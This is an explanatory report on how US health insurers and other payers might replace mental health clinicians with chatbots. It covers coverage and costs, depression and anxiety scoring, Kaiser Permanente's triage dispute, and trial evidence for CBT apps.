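# Health insurers and the replacement of mental health clinicians by chatbots

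## How mental health care is paid for and what the chatbots are

Psychotherapy, a course of structured conversations with a trained clinician, is one of the standard treatments for depression and anxiety. Patients in the United States usually share its cost with an insurer, a public programme such as Medicare, or an employer. Health economists use the term "payer" for whoever bears the cost and sets the terms of coverage. Those terms largely determine which treatment a patient gets, from whom and how soon.

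Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people have also begun discussing their mental health with AI chatbots. An AI chatbot is software that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. It is available at any hour and costs far less than a clinician's time, so a payer that wants to spend less has some reason to prefer it. Substitution would mean that a patient gets software instead of care they would otherwise have received from a clinician. Whether payers could bring that about depends partly on how mental health care is paid for now.

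### The payers

Employment is the largest source of health insurance in the United States. In 2024, 53.8% of the population had insurance through employment for at least part of the year, 19.1% had Medicare and 17.6% had Medicaid, according to the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*. Some people had more than one type of coverage.

An employer can buy a policy from a commercial insurer such as Aetna or Cigna, which then bears the financial risk of its members falling ill. Or it can fund its own plan, paying claims with its own money and hiring an insurer, often one of the same companies, to process them. Workers may not know which arrangement they have, because the insurance cards can look the same. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), an annual survey by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that 71% of covered workers are in plans that their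 employer funds itself. At firms with 200 or more workers, the share is 85%. So for most covered workers, the employer gains first when care gets cheaper. Many employers also pay for a short counselling benefit outside the health plan, called an employee assistance programme. Large employers offer a median of six sessions, according to a Mercer survey described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Employers eye more behavioral health benefits in 2026*.

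Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It pays 80% of an approved amount for outpatient mental health care once the patient has met a yearly deductible, and the patient pays the rest (Medicare Interactive). Members can instead join a Medicare Advantage plan, where a private insurer runs the benefit and sets its own cost-sharing. Medicaid covers people with low incomes. The states run it with state and federal money, and each state sets its own fees. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) counted 29.8 million people with no insurance, or 8.8% of the population, for February to June 2026.

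Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and provides free talking therapy, so the payer and the provider are largely one system. In Germany, most residents belong to statutory sickness funds, which are non-profit insurers funded by wage contributions that must cover benefits set by law.

### One patient, ten sessions

Suppose a 34-year-old office worker has depression and her employer funds its own health plan. Ten therapy sessions would be fairly ordinary for her. *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US* (Zhu, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 9.4 visits in 2017 among commercially insured adults who had in-network therapy.

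A woman tells her family doctor that she has slept badly for two months and lost interest in most things. The doctor diagnoses depression and recommends therapy. Her employer has already decided, when it chose her health plan, whether psychotherapy is covered and which licensed professions may provide it.

Next she needs a therapist in the plan's network, the list of clinicians who have agreed to accept its fees. This is where many patients get stuck. Zhu and colleagues collected the listings of 175,083 psychotherapists from a national directory in 2023 and found that about a third took no insurance of any kind. If she picks one of those, she may have to pay the whole bill. (Parity and network adequacy laws put some limits on how restrictive the benefit and how thin the network can be.)

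The plan may also require prior authorisation, which means it must approve a treatment before the treatment begins. Plans commonly waive this for weekly therapy but require it for more expensive care, such as intensive day programmes. Some apply step therapy, which means they cover a more expensive treatment only after a cheaper one has failed.

After each visit, the therapist sends the plan a claim with a diagnosis and a billing code: 90791 for the first evaluation, 90834 for a 45-minute session, or 90837 for an hour. The plan pays only for medically necessary care. *Medicare Resources for Mental Health Care*, a consumer guide, defines this as care needed "according to accepted standards of medicine" to diagnose or treat the condition. That definition is open to interpretation, and much depends on who writes the standards. For example, a reviewer working for the plan might ask for the treatment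 plan and evidence of progress around the eighth session. If the reviewer concludes that the patient has recovered or the sessions are not helping, the plan can stop paying before the tenth.

Prior authorisation, review and step therapy are together called utilisation management. Employers are slowly adding more of it. KFF found that 10% of large firms had introduced new requirements of this kind for some services in response to the costs projected for 2026.

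Clinicians who use the practice software SimplePractice received an average of $99.75 a session from insurers in 2025, and $139.75 from patients who paid for themselves, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most mental health practitioners satisfied with work, financially stable, SimplePractice finds*. At roughly $100 a session, the ten sessions cost $1,000. Most covered workers have a deductible, an amount they must spend themselves each year before the plan pays for most services, and KFF puts the average at $1,955. If the deductible applies to therapy and she has had no other care that year, she pays the full $1,000 and her employer pays nothing. If the plan charges a flat copayment instead, at KFF's average of $46 for a specialist, she pays $460 and her employer pays $540. A payer would therefore often save much less than the therapist's fee by replacing her therapist.

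Prices also vary a great deal by setting. *Commercial Price Variation for 11 Outpatient-Based Psychiatric Services* (King, Skydel and colleagues, 2026) covers the rates that the four largest private insurers negotiated with hospitals. The median for a 45-minute session was $170, but a tenth of rates were $96 or less and a tenth were $399 or more. Medicare's 2026 rate for an hour with a psychologist is $167.00, up from $154.29 in 2025, according to APA Services, the professional arm of the American Psychological Association. Medicaid tends to pay least. Zhu and colleagues put its average at $82.77 for 45 minutes, when therapists were asking cash patients for $143.26.

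### How clinicians score depression and anxiety

Reviewers, clinicians and trial researchers mostly measure progress with two short questionnaires. In one, the PHQ-9, patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total ranges from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 or more as severe. The usual cut-off for probable depression is 10.

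Suppose the office worker gives 3 to poor sleep; 2 each to low mood, loss of interest, tiredness and feeling like a failure; 1 each to appetite and concentration; and 0 to slowed or restless movement and to thoughts of death or self-harm. Her total is 13. After the tenth session it is 7, which is below the cut-off, and the six-point drop is more than the five points that clinicians commonly treat as a real change. But researchers often define response as a fall of at least half, which she narrowly misses, and remission as a score under 5, which she has not reached. A payer that ties money or further sessions to "improvement" has to choose among these definitions, and its choice would determine whether she counts as improved.

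The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions and a total from 0 to 21, and its usual cut-off is also 10. If she scores 2 on each of the three questions about nervousness and worry, 1 each on trouble relaxing, irritability and dread, and 0 on restlessness, her total is 9, the top of the mild range.

Both are screening tools that rely on the patient's own answers, and neither provides a diagnosis. A patient who scores 3 on the PHQ-9's self-harm question and little on the rest may need urgent help but could still be rated "mild" overall, so clinicians check that answer separately.

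### How scarce clinicians are

About 137 million people, 40% of the US population, live in areas federally designated as short of mental health professionals, according to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025). At the end of 2025, the supply in those areas met about 27% of the need, and lifting the designations would have taken 6,800 more practitioners, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. These numbers are less reliable than they seem because many of the designations, as Becker's Behavioral Health notes, are based on the ratio of psychiatrists to population, and so may miss the psychologists, social workers and counsellors who also provide care. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' forecasts do cover those professions. If current patterns of use continue, the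 center expects the supply of psychologists to meet 48% of demand in 2038, and that of mental health counsellors 55%.

Evidence on waiting times is mixed. The same federal brief repeats an estimate that the national average wait for mental health and addiction services is 48 days. Yet more than 60% of the clinicians in SimplePractice's survey had an opening within seven days. *The Financial State of Private Practice 2026* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 therapists by Heard, a company that sells accounting software to therapists, found that 79% kept no waiting list.

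Both could be right, because the two companies' surveys describe private practice, where only about a quarter of therapists take Medicaid and a similar or smaller share take Medicare. A patient who can pay $150 in cash may get an appointment next week in a city where a Medicaid patient waits for months. Of the 29.5 million adults who had a mental illness in 2024 and got no treatment, only 6.1 million felt that they needed it. Among adults with a mental illness and an unmet need, 65% gave cost as a main reason. The shortage therefore seems to be at least partly one of clinicians willing to work at the payers' rates. Payers could ease that part of the shortage by raising their fees, or avoid it by using software instead of clinicians.

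### Four kinds of product

People use "mental health chatbot" for products that differ a good deal in how they work and in who answers for them.

| Product | What the user gets | Who usually pays | Does it claim to treat a disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted CBT app | Exercises from a fixed script | The user or an employer; sometimes an insurer or public programme | Only if sold as a digital therapeutic |
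| General AI chatbot | Open conversation on any subject | The user, or no one for a free version | No |
| AI chatbot built for mental health | Open conversation aimed at emotional support | The user, by subscription; some employers | Usually not, whatever its name suggests |
| AI service supervised by clinicians | AI support, with a licensed clinician responsible for the care | An employer or insurer, through a contract or the clinician's fee | The clinicians do; the software alone may not |

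Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches patients to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change the habits that go with them. It is structured enough to turn into a series of lessons, which is roughly what a CBT app does. The app's text is usually written in advance, so a reviewer can check all of it before anyone uses the app. This isn't possible with a language model, because it composes each reply during the conversation.

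Some CBT apps are digital therapeutics, software sold as a treatment for a diagnosed condition and usually cleared by a device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes the split between these and general wellness apps as what determines how their makers earn money. Makers of wellness apps mostly avoid regulation and earn money from subscriptions and sales to employers, while makers of therapeutics accept regulation in the hope that insurers will pay. Since 2025, Medicare has had billing codes for clinicians who use cleared devices with their patients.

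General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not designed as therapy, but most people who seek mental health support from chatbots seem to use them. In a poll by the charity Mental Health UK, 66% of those who had turned to chatbots for support had used a general one and 29% had used one made for mental health, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

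The chatbots built for mental health are the least clearly defined group. *Your New Therapist*, from KFF Health News, reports finding about 45 "AI therapy" apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. One listed an annual plan at $690, about the price of five sessions with a therapist for a patient paying cash. The makers often advertise therapy but state in the small print that the app cannot diagnose or treat disease. One product with "AI Therapy Chat" in its name has a privacy policy that rules out "medical advice, diagnosis, treatment, or crisis intervention". These apps can be more like the general chatbots than their marketing implies, because smaller companies often build on a model from OpenAI or another large developer. Some founders told KFF Health News they worried that their apps would inherit the model's safety flaws.

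In a supervised service, a licensed clinician assesses the patient and remains responsible while the software handles some of the contact. A service could be called supervised whether the therapist reads every exchange or only glances at a weekly dashboard, so a payer's contract would have to specify how much supervision it was buying.

### How many people use chatbots this way

In early 2026 KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29. These figures include a lot of light use, such as looking up symptoms, but 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had sought a chatbot's help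 when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, gave KFF Health News a much rougher estimate. He said that, according to OpenAI engineers, 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support, which would be 40 to 80 million people worldwide.

Most people who use chatbots for mental health advice were not sent to them by an insurer or other payer. Many seem to have turned to chatbots because they were uninsured. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, though some of the gap is because uninsured adults are younger. Only 42% of those who used AI for their mental health later saw a mental health professional. The poll doesn't show how many of the rest would have seen one if chatbots did not exist,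 so we can't tell from it how much chatbots are already replacing clinicians.

Despite heavy use of chatbots, public confidence in them is limited. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for depression, while 17% thought the reverse and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30 were more confident, with 23% expecting chatbots to do more to help, but 41% still expected them to do more harm.

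## When a payer replaces a clinician, and why it might

Whether a chatbot has replaced a clinician depends on what the patient would have had without it. Suppose the office worker from the earlier example, with her PHQ-9 score of 13, talks to a chatbot every evening. This is substitution if she would otherwise be seeing a therapist, but not if she would otherwise have had no care, however bad the chatbot is. Nobody can observe what she would otherwise have had, and much of the disagreement about chatbots in mental health care comes from different guesses about it.

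A chatbot can also supplement a clinician when the patient keeps all her sessions and practises with the software in between. Or it can extend a clinician by taking over some of the work, so that the clinician can treat more people. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, predicts roughly this kind of care in NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, with clinicians still providing therapy while AI helps patients with their homework and reports back on how they are doing.

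Using a chatbot to extend a therapist's reach can fairly easily turn into replacing some of her care. A therapist who sees 30 patients every week could treat 120 if she saw each one every four weeks, with a chatbot in between. The 90 new patients may have had nobody before, so they would gain, but the original 30 would lose three of every four sessions. A payer could describe the whole change as wider access, although that is true only for the new patients.

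People who defend chatbots often compare them with no care, which can be fair given the shortage of clinicians. By that standard a chatbot only has to do a little good and very little harm, rather than be about as good as a therapist. But a payer partly decides which comparison applies. If a plan pays therapists so little that few join its network, it may be able to say truthfully that its members have no alternative to the chatbot. When a plan covers therapy, it seems more reasonable to compare the chatbot with the therapy the plan owes its members.

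### Six cases

| Case | What the patient would otherwise have had | Substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist sets chatbot exercises between weekly sessions, which continue | The same sessions | No, the chatbot supplements them |
| An uninsured man talks to a free chatbot | Probably nothing | No, and no payer is involved |
| A plan stops paying for therapy after six sessions and offers a chatbot | Perhaps four more sessions | Yes, if she still needed them |
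| A plan offers a chatbot during a four-month wait for a therapist | The wait, then therapy | Only if she loses the therapy |
| A member who could see a therapist prefers a chatbot | Therapy | Yes, by her own choice |
| An online questionnaire refers a member to a self-care app, where a clinician used to take the call | A clinician's assessment, then whatever the clinician advised | Yes for the assessment, unclear for the treatment |

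Whether a chatbot offered during the four-month wait replaces a therapist depends on what the plan does next. The chatbot only fills a gap if the patient keeps her place and starts therapy in month four, but it replaces her therapist if the plan closes her referral because she is "already in care". In an intermediate case, she gets her therapy, but the plan stops trying to shorten the wait for everyone else because fewer people are complaining.

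When a patient prefers a chatbot, it is hard to know how much of that preference comes from price and waiting times. Ten therapy sessions could cost her $460 in copayments, and the chatbot may be free. A reasonable test is whether she would still choose the chatbot if both cost the same and could start this week. Some people would. Christopher AhnAllen, a psychologist at Mass General Brigham hospital, says in Truthdig's *AI's Threat to Mental Health Care* that going online may reduce the stigma of seeking help, especially for children who don't want to ask their parents for a therapist.

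### How a payer could bring it about

The most direct way for a payer to replace a clinician would be to require members to try a chatbot before it covers therapy, as a form of step therapy. There seem to be no public reports of an insurer doing this. That is fairly weak evidence that none does, since such a rule could be in plan documents that few outsiders read. But the rule would also be an unusually visible way to save money, and payers have less visible ways to do so.

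A plan could offer the chatbot free and keep the copayment for therapy. The nearest reported example comes from Arizona, where Brianna Reinhold owns a practice with three therapy centres. She told Truthdig that some of her clients had received letters pointing them to an online Blue Cross service that uses AI for mental health and offering three sessions without a copayment. Truthdig's report includes no reply from the insurer, and Reinhold is in a dispute with the insurer over $298,000 it wants back from her practice. Her account also doesn't make clear whether the clients would be talking to a chatbot or to a clinician who uses AI.

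A thin network could have the same effect without any letter. If members can't find a therapist with an opening, and the plan's website lists an app, some will use the app. Payers influence how thin the network is through their fees and audits. Reinhold says her practice and three others in Arizona face demands for a combined $1.4 million after audits, and she now offers $100 sessions to clients who pay for themselves.

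Software can also replace licensed staff at intake, where someone decides what kind of care a new patient needs and how soon. This may matter more than it seems, because a patient who never gets a referral to a therapist isn't counted as having lost one.

Finally, a payer can give a clinic or health system a fixed sum per patient and let it decide how to spend the money. The provider then keeps whatever it doesn't spend on clinicians' time, so it has a reason to use software even if the payer never mentions software. (Medicare is testing payments that depend partly on measured improvement, which should weaken that temptation.)

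### The strike at Kaiser Permanente

The best-documented dispute is about intake. Kaiser Permanente, a California-based non-profit, is both an insurer and a provider, so it collects premiums and employs many of the therapists. On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 of its mental health staff in Northern California and the Central Valley went on strike for a day. More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026). The mental health staff belong to the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), and their contract had expired at the end of September 2025.

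NUHW's *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026) cites a change in triage as the legal basis for the strike. Under the old system, a new patient spoke by phone with a licensed clinician for 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, checked for risk of self-harm and made a preliminary diagnosis. The clinician could then send the patient to an emergency room, book an urgent appointment within 48 hours, or book a routine one within ten business days.

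According to NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025), Kaiser gave these calls in 2024 to telephone staff with no clinical licence, who read scripted questions and use an algorithm to decide when a therapist should see the patient. The union says the calls typically last less than three minutes. Patients with anxiety or depression can also fill in an online questionnaire that Kaiser calls an e-visit. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician, told NPR that her team in Walnut Creek had gone from nine people to three.

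Kaiser's 2025 contract with its mental health staff in Southern California states that new technology, including AI, is meant "not to replace but to assist" them. The union also complained about Kaiser's refusal to agree to the same words in Northern California. According to NUHW, when its negotiators asked whether this meant layoffs, Kaiser's managers answered that they wanted "flexibility".

Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told its staff that the claim about replacing them was "categorically untrue". It said it had increased the number of its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% in five years and had never laid any off there. It also said AI does not make care decisions. Insurance Journal reports that Kaiser does not currently use AI for therapy, but that the union fears the technology will become good enough to tempt Kaiser to do so.

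Both sides could be mostly right. Kaiser's figures show how many clinicians it employs, while the union objects mainly to who does the first assessment. A health system can hire therapists and, in the same year, stop having them assess patients by phone. Patients might benefit if the clinicians who used to do triage now provide therapy and the new system rarely sends anyone to the wrong place.

It is hard to tell whether this happens rarely. In *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026), Khalsa said that on a typical day up to a third of her nearly two dozen calls are with people who have struggled to get appropriate care. She also described delays of weeks and cases where the new system had missed a past suicide attempt. These claims are serious, but they come from staff in a contract dispute, and the article's publisher, Capital & Main, discloses that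 it receives some of its funding from the union. The remaining triage clinicians may also hear disproportionately from patients the new system failed.

### Four test visits

In July, NUHW (2026) complained to regulators about the e-visit and sent them somewhat better evidence. Over seven weeks, Kaiser members completed the questionnaire four times with different levels of symptoms. The questionnaire has fifteen questions, eight from the PHQ-9 and all seven from the GAD-7.

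| Depression score (of 24) | Anxiety score (of 21) | What the e-visit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the local clinic as another option |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

The first result doesn't seem very damning, since a clinician might also suggest an app or a class to someone with almost no symptoms. The last one is more worrying. Scores of 24 and 21 are the highest possible, so this person reported every symptom nearly every day, and the e-visit offered a link for booking therapy without indicating how soon it should start. Kaiser also left out the PHQ-9's question about self-harm. An opening page tells anyone with thoughts of self-harm to call the clinic instead, which relies on very depressed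 people to read the instructions and call.

The middle two results matter most for substitution. According to Romeo, Meru Health is a 12-week programme of short videos and activities that includes up to four video or phone sessions with a licensed therapist. The office worker, who scored 13 for depression and 9 for anxiety, would probably have received the same recommendation. She would then get at most four sessions with a therapist instead of about ten, and software would replace the rest. This is partial substitution if Kaiser's former triage clinicians would have booked her for ordinary therapy.

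In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), Kaiser responds that the e-visit does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and is only one of several ways to get care. Every screen shows a phone number for a live person. Kaiser had earlier written that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that patients hear back within four hours, but the union's screenshots show recommendations arriving within seconds. A clinician may review the answers afterwards, but Kaiser has not explained how the tool works. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, is investigating.

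The e-visit looks like a short questionnaire with cut-off scores, a much older technology than a chatbot, and may not be AI in the usual sense. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor announced a settlement over allegations that Kaiser had too few providers in its networks and had used patients' answers to questionnaires to keep them from care. Kaiser agreed to pay members at least $28 million for treatment they had found outside the network, according to Claims Journal's *Kaiser Reaches $30M Settlement With Labor Department Over Mental Healthcare Practices* (2026). A Kaiser spokesperson told Romeo that the case did not involve AI.

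In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said the union had rejected its offer of a joint committee on AI. The committee would have made recommendations, but the union wanted a commitment in the contract. The two sides agreed to try mediation, scheduled for 11 to 14 August (Kaiser Permanente, *NUHW bargaining next steps*, 2026).

### What insurers and health systems offer now

Most products that payers are known to offer fall somewhat short of a chatbot therapist. Kaiser sends some patients to Calm, a guided meditation app, and to Meru Health. Aetna's Care Paths tool uses AI to recommend health and wellness programmes to members, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). The tool could steer members towards a chatbot if Aetna listed one.

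Limbic, a British company, may be the closest to offering a chatbot that replaces clinicians at scale. Its chatbot, Limbic Care, teaches CBT skills at any hour, and the company also sells intake software. Limbic's founder told NPR that the company was deployed across 63% of the NHS and serving patients in 13 US states. Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating Limbic to help members get access to care but was not using it.

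Rogers Behavioral Health, a treatment provider with facilities in ten states, already uses Limbic at intake. Erin Quinlan, who works at its centre in Madison, Wisconsin, told Romeo that a patient at very severe risk of suicide had ended up in the least intensive programme in her building. Rogers says that only licensed clinicians make its placement decisions. If so, a clinician approved that placement, and it would be useful to know how much that clinician relied on Limbic's summary.

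Insurers use AI much more for administration. In a survey reported in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 71% of companies that sell individual health insurance were using or exploring AI for utilisation management, 61% for disease management programmes and 12% to deny prior authorisation. In Britain, an AI researcher warned private medical insurers not to use chatbots for mental health at all. Insurers who spoke to Health & Protection replied that specialised systems were far less risky than general ones such as ChatGPT.

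### The argument from incentives

The worry about payers does not depend on any of them having bad intentions. It goes roughly like this:

1. The payer bears the cost of care.
2. Software costs less per patient than a clinician.
3. The payer controls which of the two the patient gets.
4. If the software is worse, the harm is hard to measure, or it falls on someone else, or it comes later.
5. So payers will substitute further than the evidence warrants.

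The first premise is only partly true. Of the office worker's $1,000 for ten sessions, her employer might pay $540, or nothing if she has not met her deductible. The payer also pays for her other medical care, so replacing her therapist could be expensive if her depression gets worse and she ends up in hospital. *The potential of AI mental health tools*, by RGA, a company that insures insurers, makes this point about relapse, which it calls a source of "huge costs". But it uses the point to argue for chatbots, which it says could spot people who are about to relapse. So the cost of untreated depression deters a payer only if the payer already suspects that the chatbot doesn't work.

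There is little evidence for the second premise. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes real-world savings from AI in mental health care as "largely theoretical" and points out that staff training, data governance and links to medical records all cost money. Its report cites a review that found internet programmes for depression and anxiety cost-effective, but those programmes were guided, so someone was still paying a person to support the patient. One contributor, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, sees no convincing evidence that even phone and video therapy have made care cheaper to provide. He wants economic studies of AI that helps clinicians, and thinks that substituting "bots for people" would create havoc. Torous told NPR that these systems could be very expensive to run because they need IT staff, infrastructure and safety measures. Many of those costs are fixed, however,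 so they should be a much bigger obstacle for a small clinic than for an insurer with millions of members.

The savings from a chatbot also depend on how many patients go on to therapy anyway. Suppose the chatbot costs an employer $50 a patient, a made-up figure, and therapy costs $540. For 100 patients, therapy alone would cost $54,000. If all of them start with the chatbot and half still need a therapist afterwards, the total is $32,000. The employer saves $22,000 whether the other 50 patients recovered or gave up.

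Patients have some control, since they can pay cash if they can afford it and can sometimes leave a plan they dislike. Employers want staff who are healthy and reasonably happy with their benefits, and a large employer can complain loudly. San Francisco and other local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year, according to KQED's *'Unacceptable': San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser's Approach to AI in Mental Health*. In July 2026, the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's mental health care and use of AI, but Kaiser declined to attend. By early September, the board had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care, according to Gokhale (2026), *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*. Customers do notice, but an employer with 300 workers probably has little influence if customers paying half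 a billion dollars a year can't get an insurer to attend a hearing.

The fourth premise is also more plausible because members change plans. If a patient's depression returns two years later, a different insurer may be paying for her care. The PHQ-9 can in principle measure outcomes in a few minutes, but people who stop using an app rarely fill in a last questionnaire. Liability might make payers more careful, though the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report leaves open who is responsible when an AI system mishandles a patient in distress.

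Regulators can make some of the harm expensive for insurers. Since 2023, Kaiser has agreed to settlements worth more than $231 million over access to mental health care, and it must invest most of that money in better services. The total is about 2.5% of Kaiser's net income for last year, which KQED reports as $9.3 billion.

The premises hold up moderately well, at least for large payers. The best objection to the conclusion is that payers mostly haven't replaced clinicians yet. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR in the spring of 2026 that she had not seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care, and many mental health apps are still available only to people who pay for them privately. Payers were also limiting therapy long before they had chatbots. California fined Kaiser $4 million in 2014 over long waits between appointments. But with a chatbot, a plan with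 too few therapists can now offer its members something the same day, which may make them less likely to complain to a regulator.

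## What trials of CBT apps show

An employer that wants to offer staff an app in place of a therapist needs to know whether the app works about as well. Researchers have run well over a hundred trials of mental health apps, many based on CBT, and of earlier computer and internet programmes. But they most often compared the software with a waiting list or no treatment, usually over a few weeks. Such trials can show whether an app is better than nothing, which is a much easier test than matching a therapist.

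### Effect sizes and waiting lists

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the results to a common scale, the effect size. They take the difference between two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average in the comparison group − average in the app group) ÷ standard deviation

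By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores is 5 points, an effect of 0.28 is a difference of 1.4 points, well short of the five that count as a real change. But 1.4 is an average, so it could mean that 28 patients in 100 improved by five points each and the rest did not improve.

In an invented example, three groups of patients all start with an average score of 13, the same as the office worker's. After two months, people on a waiting list average 11, because depression often improves a little without treatment. Those using an app average 9.6, and those seeing a therapist average 8. The app's maker can truthfully advertise that it beats the waiting list by 1.4 points. The app also trails the therapist by 1.6 points, but a trial with only the first two groups would not show this.

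Real results can differ in the same way. *Digital health interventions for mental health disorders* (Crocamo, Palpella and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 meta-analyses (studies that statistically combine many trials) of digital treatments for people with diagnosed disorders. Positive numbers here favour the software.

| Disorder | Effect against a waiting list | Effect against an active treatment |
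|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Social anxiety disorder | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Panic disorder | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Specific phobias | 1.11 | −0.30 |

When the software is compared with a waiting list, the results for panic disorder and phobias are almost the same. When it is compared with another treatment, it does about as well for panic disorder but seems to do worse for phobias, although the phobia result narrowly misses statistical significance. So a payer can't infer from a comparison with a waiting list how an app compares with another treatment.

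I would be wrong to read the last column as a comparison with therapists, though, and so would a payer.

"Active treatment" covers whatever the original reviewers gave that label, and it would be surprising if internet CBT really outperformed a good therapist by 0.3 for depression. The depression figure in the middle column combines comparisons with waiting lists, usual care and placebos. Crocamo and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for every number in the table as very low.

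### What a non-inferiority trial must fix in advance

To show that an app is about as good as a therapist, researchers need a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is worse than another by more than a set margin. They have to choose the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough for the app to pass.

Suppose the margin is two PHQ-9 points. The app group ends 0.5 points worse than the therapy group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.3 points better to 2.3 points worse. The app fails the test because it could plausibly be more than two points worse. A press release could still say that the trial "found no difference", because the difference isn't statistically significant.

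Small trials often find no significant difference simply because they are small. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and two treatments are equally effective, researchers need roughly 100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of showing that one is less than two points worse than the other. They need roughly 400 in each group if the margin is one point.

That can tempt researchers to choose a loose margin. *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports a trial of two online therapies for depressive symptoms. The usual method would have set the margin at 0.11 standard deviations and required thousands of participants. The researchers chose 0.33, which they acknowledged was liberal. They also estimated the established treatment's entire benefit over a control group at 0.33, so a new treatment barely better than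 nothing could in principle have passed.

Researchers must also decide in advance which score to compare, when to measure it, how much therapy the comparison group gets, and how to count people who never use their treatment. Non-use is a particular problem because if hardly anyone in either group uses their treatment, the two groups will probably have similar scores, and the app will look as good as the alternative.

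### The app trials

*Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 randomised trials. Compared with control groups, apps had an effect size of 0.28 on depression, among 33,567 participants, and 0.26 on generalised anxiety, among 22,394. For depression, one extra person would benefit for about every 12 given an app. The effects persisted at later follow-ups and when the researchers excluded small trials and those at higher risk of bias. Apps with CBT features had larger effects on depression than those without.

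Newer analyses mostly agree that there is a benefit, but not on its size. Araib, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, found a larger effect, 0.46, in 17 trials published since 2020. Those trials had only 2,821 participants in total, however, and there were signs of publication bias, which arises when disappointing trials are less likely to be published. A 2025 review by Kulke and colleagues covered 72 trials of apps that people used without any other therapy. According to HealthManagement.org's *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms*, the review found small effects on depression and anxiety after correcting for publication bias. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* covers older internet programmes, and its estimate of the effect on depression falls from 0.31 to 0.22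 after adjusting for missing trials and leaving out the weakest ones. Software alone seems to have an effect of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with little or no treatment.

It is less clear whether that applies to the office worker. *Identifying what works in mental health apps* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) analysed 169 app trials with 41,807 participants. In 135 of the trials, the participants were not clinically ill or had symptoms below the clinical threshold. The trials lasted six weeks on average, and about half of the comparison groups were on a waiting list or got nothing. But the office worker's PHQ-9 score of 13 is above the usual cut-off, and her alternative is ten sessions with a therapist.

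Kraiss and colleagues also examined the apps' content and found that two products labeled CBT can contain quite different exercises. Apps with more techniques tended to help more. Activity scheduling, where patients plan activities instead of waiting until they feel like doing them, was among the techniques most reliably linked to improvement in depression. A payer could reasonably ask a vendor which techniques its app teaches.

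### Guided and unguided programmes

Much of the best evidence for CBT software comes from guided programmes, in which a person keeps in regular contact with the patient by phone or message. Of the 32 results that Crocamo and colleagues collected, 20 came mostly or entirely from guided programmes and only two from wholly unguided ones. They found no overall sign that unguided programmes were less effective, but they had little data on wholly unguided programmes.

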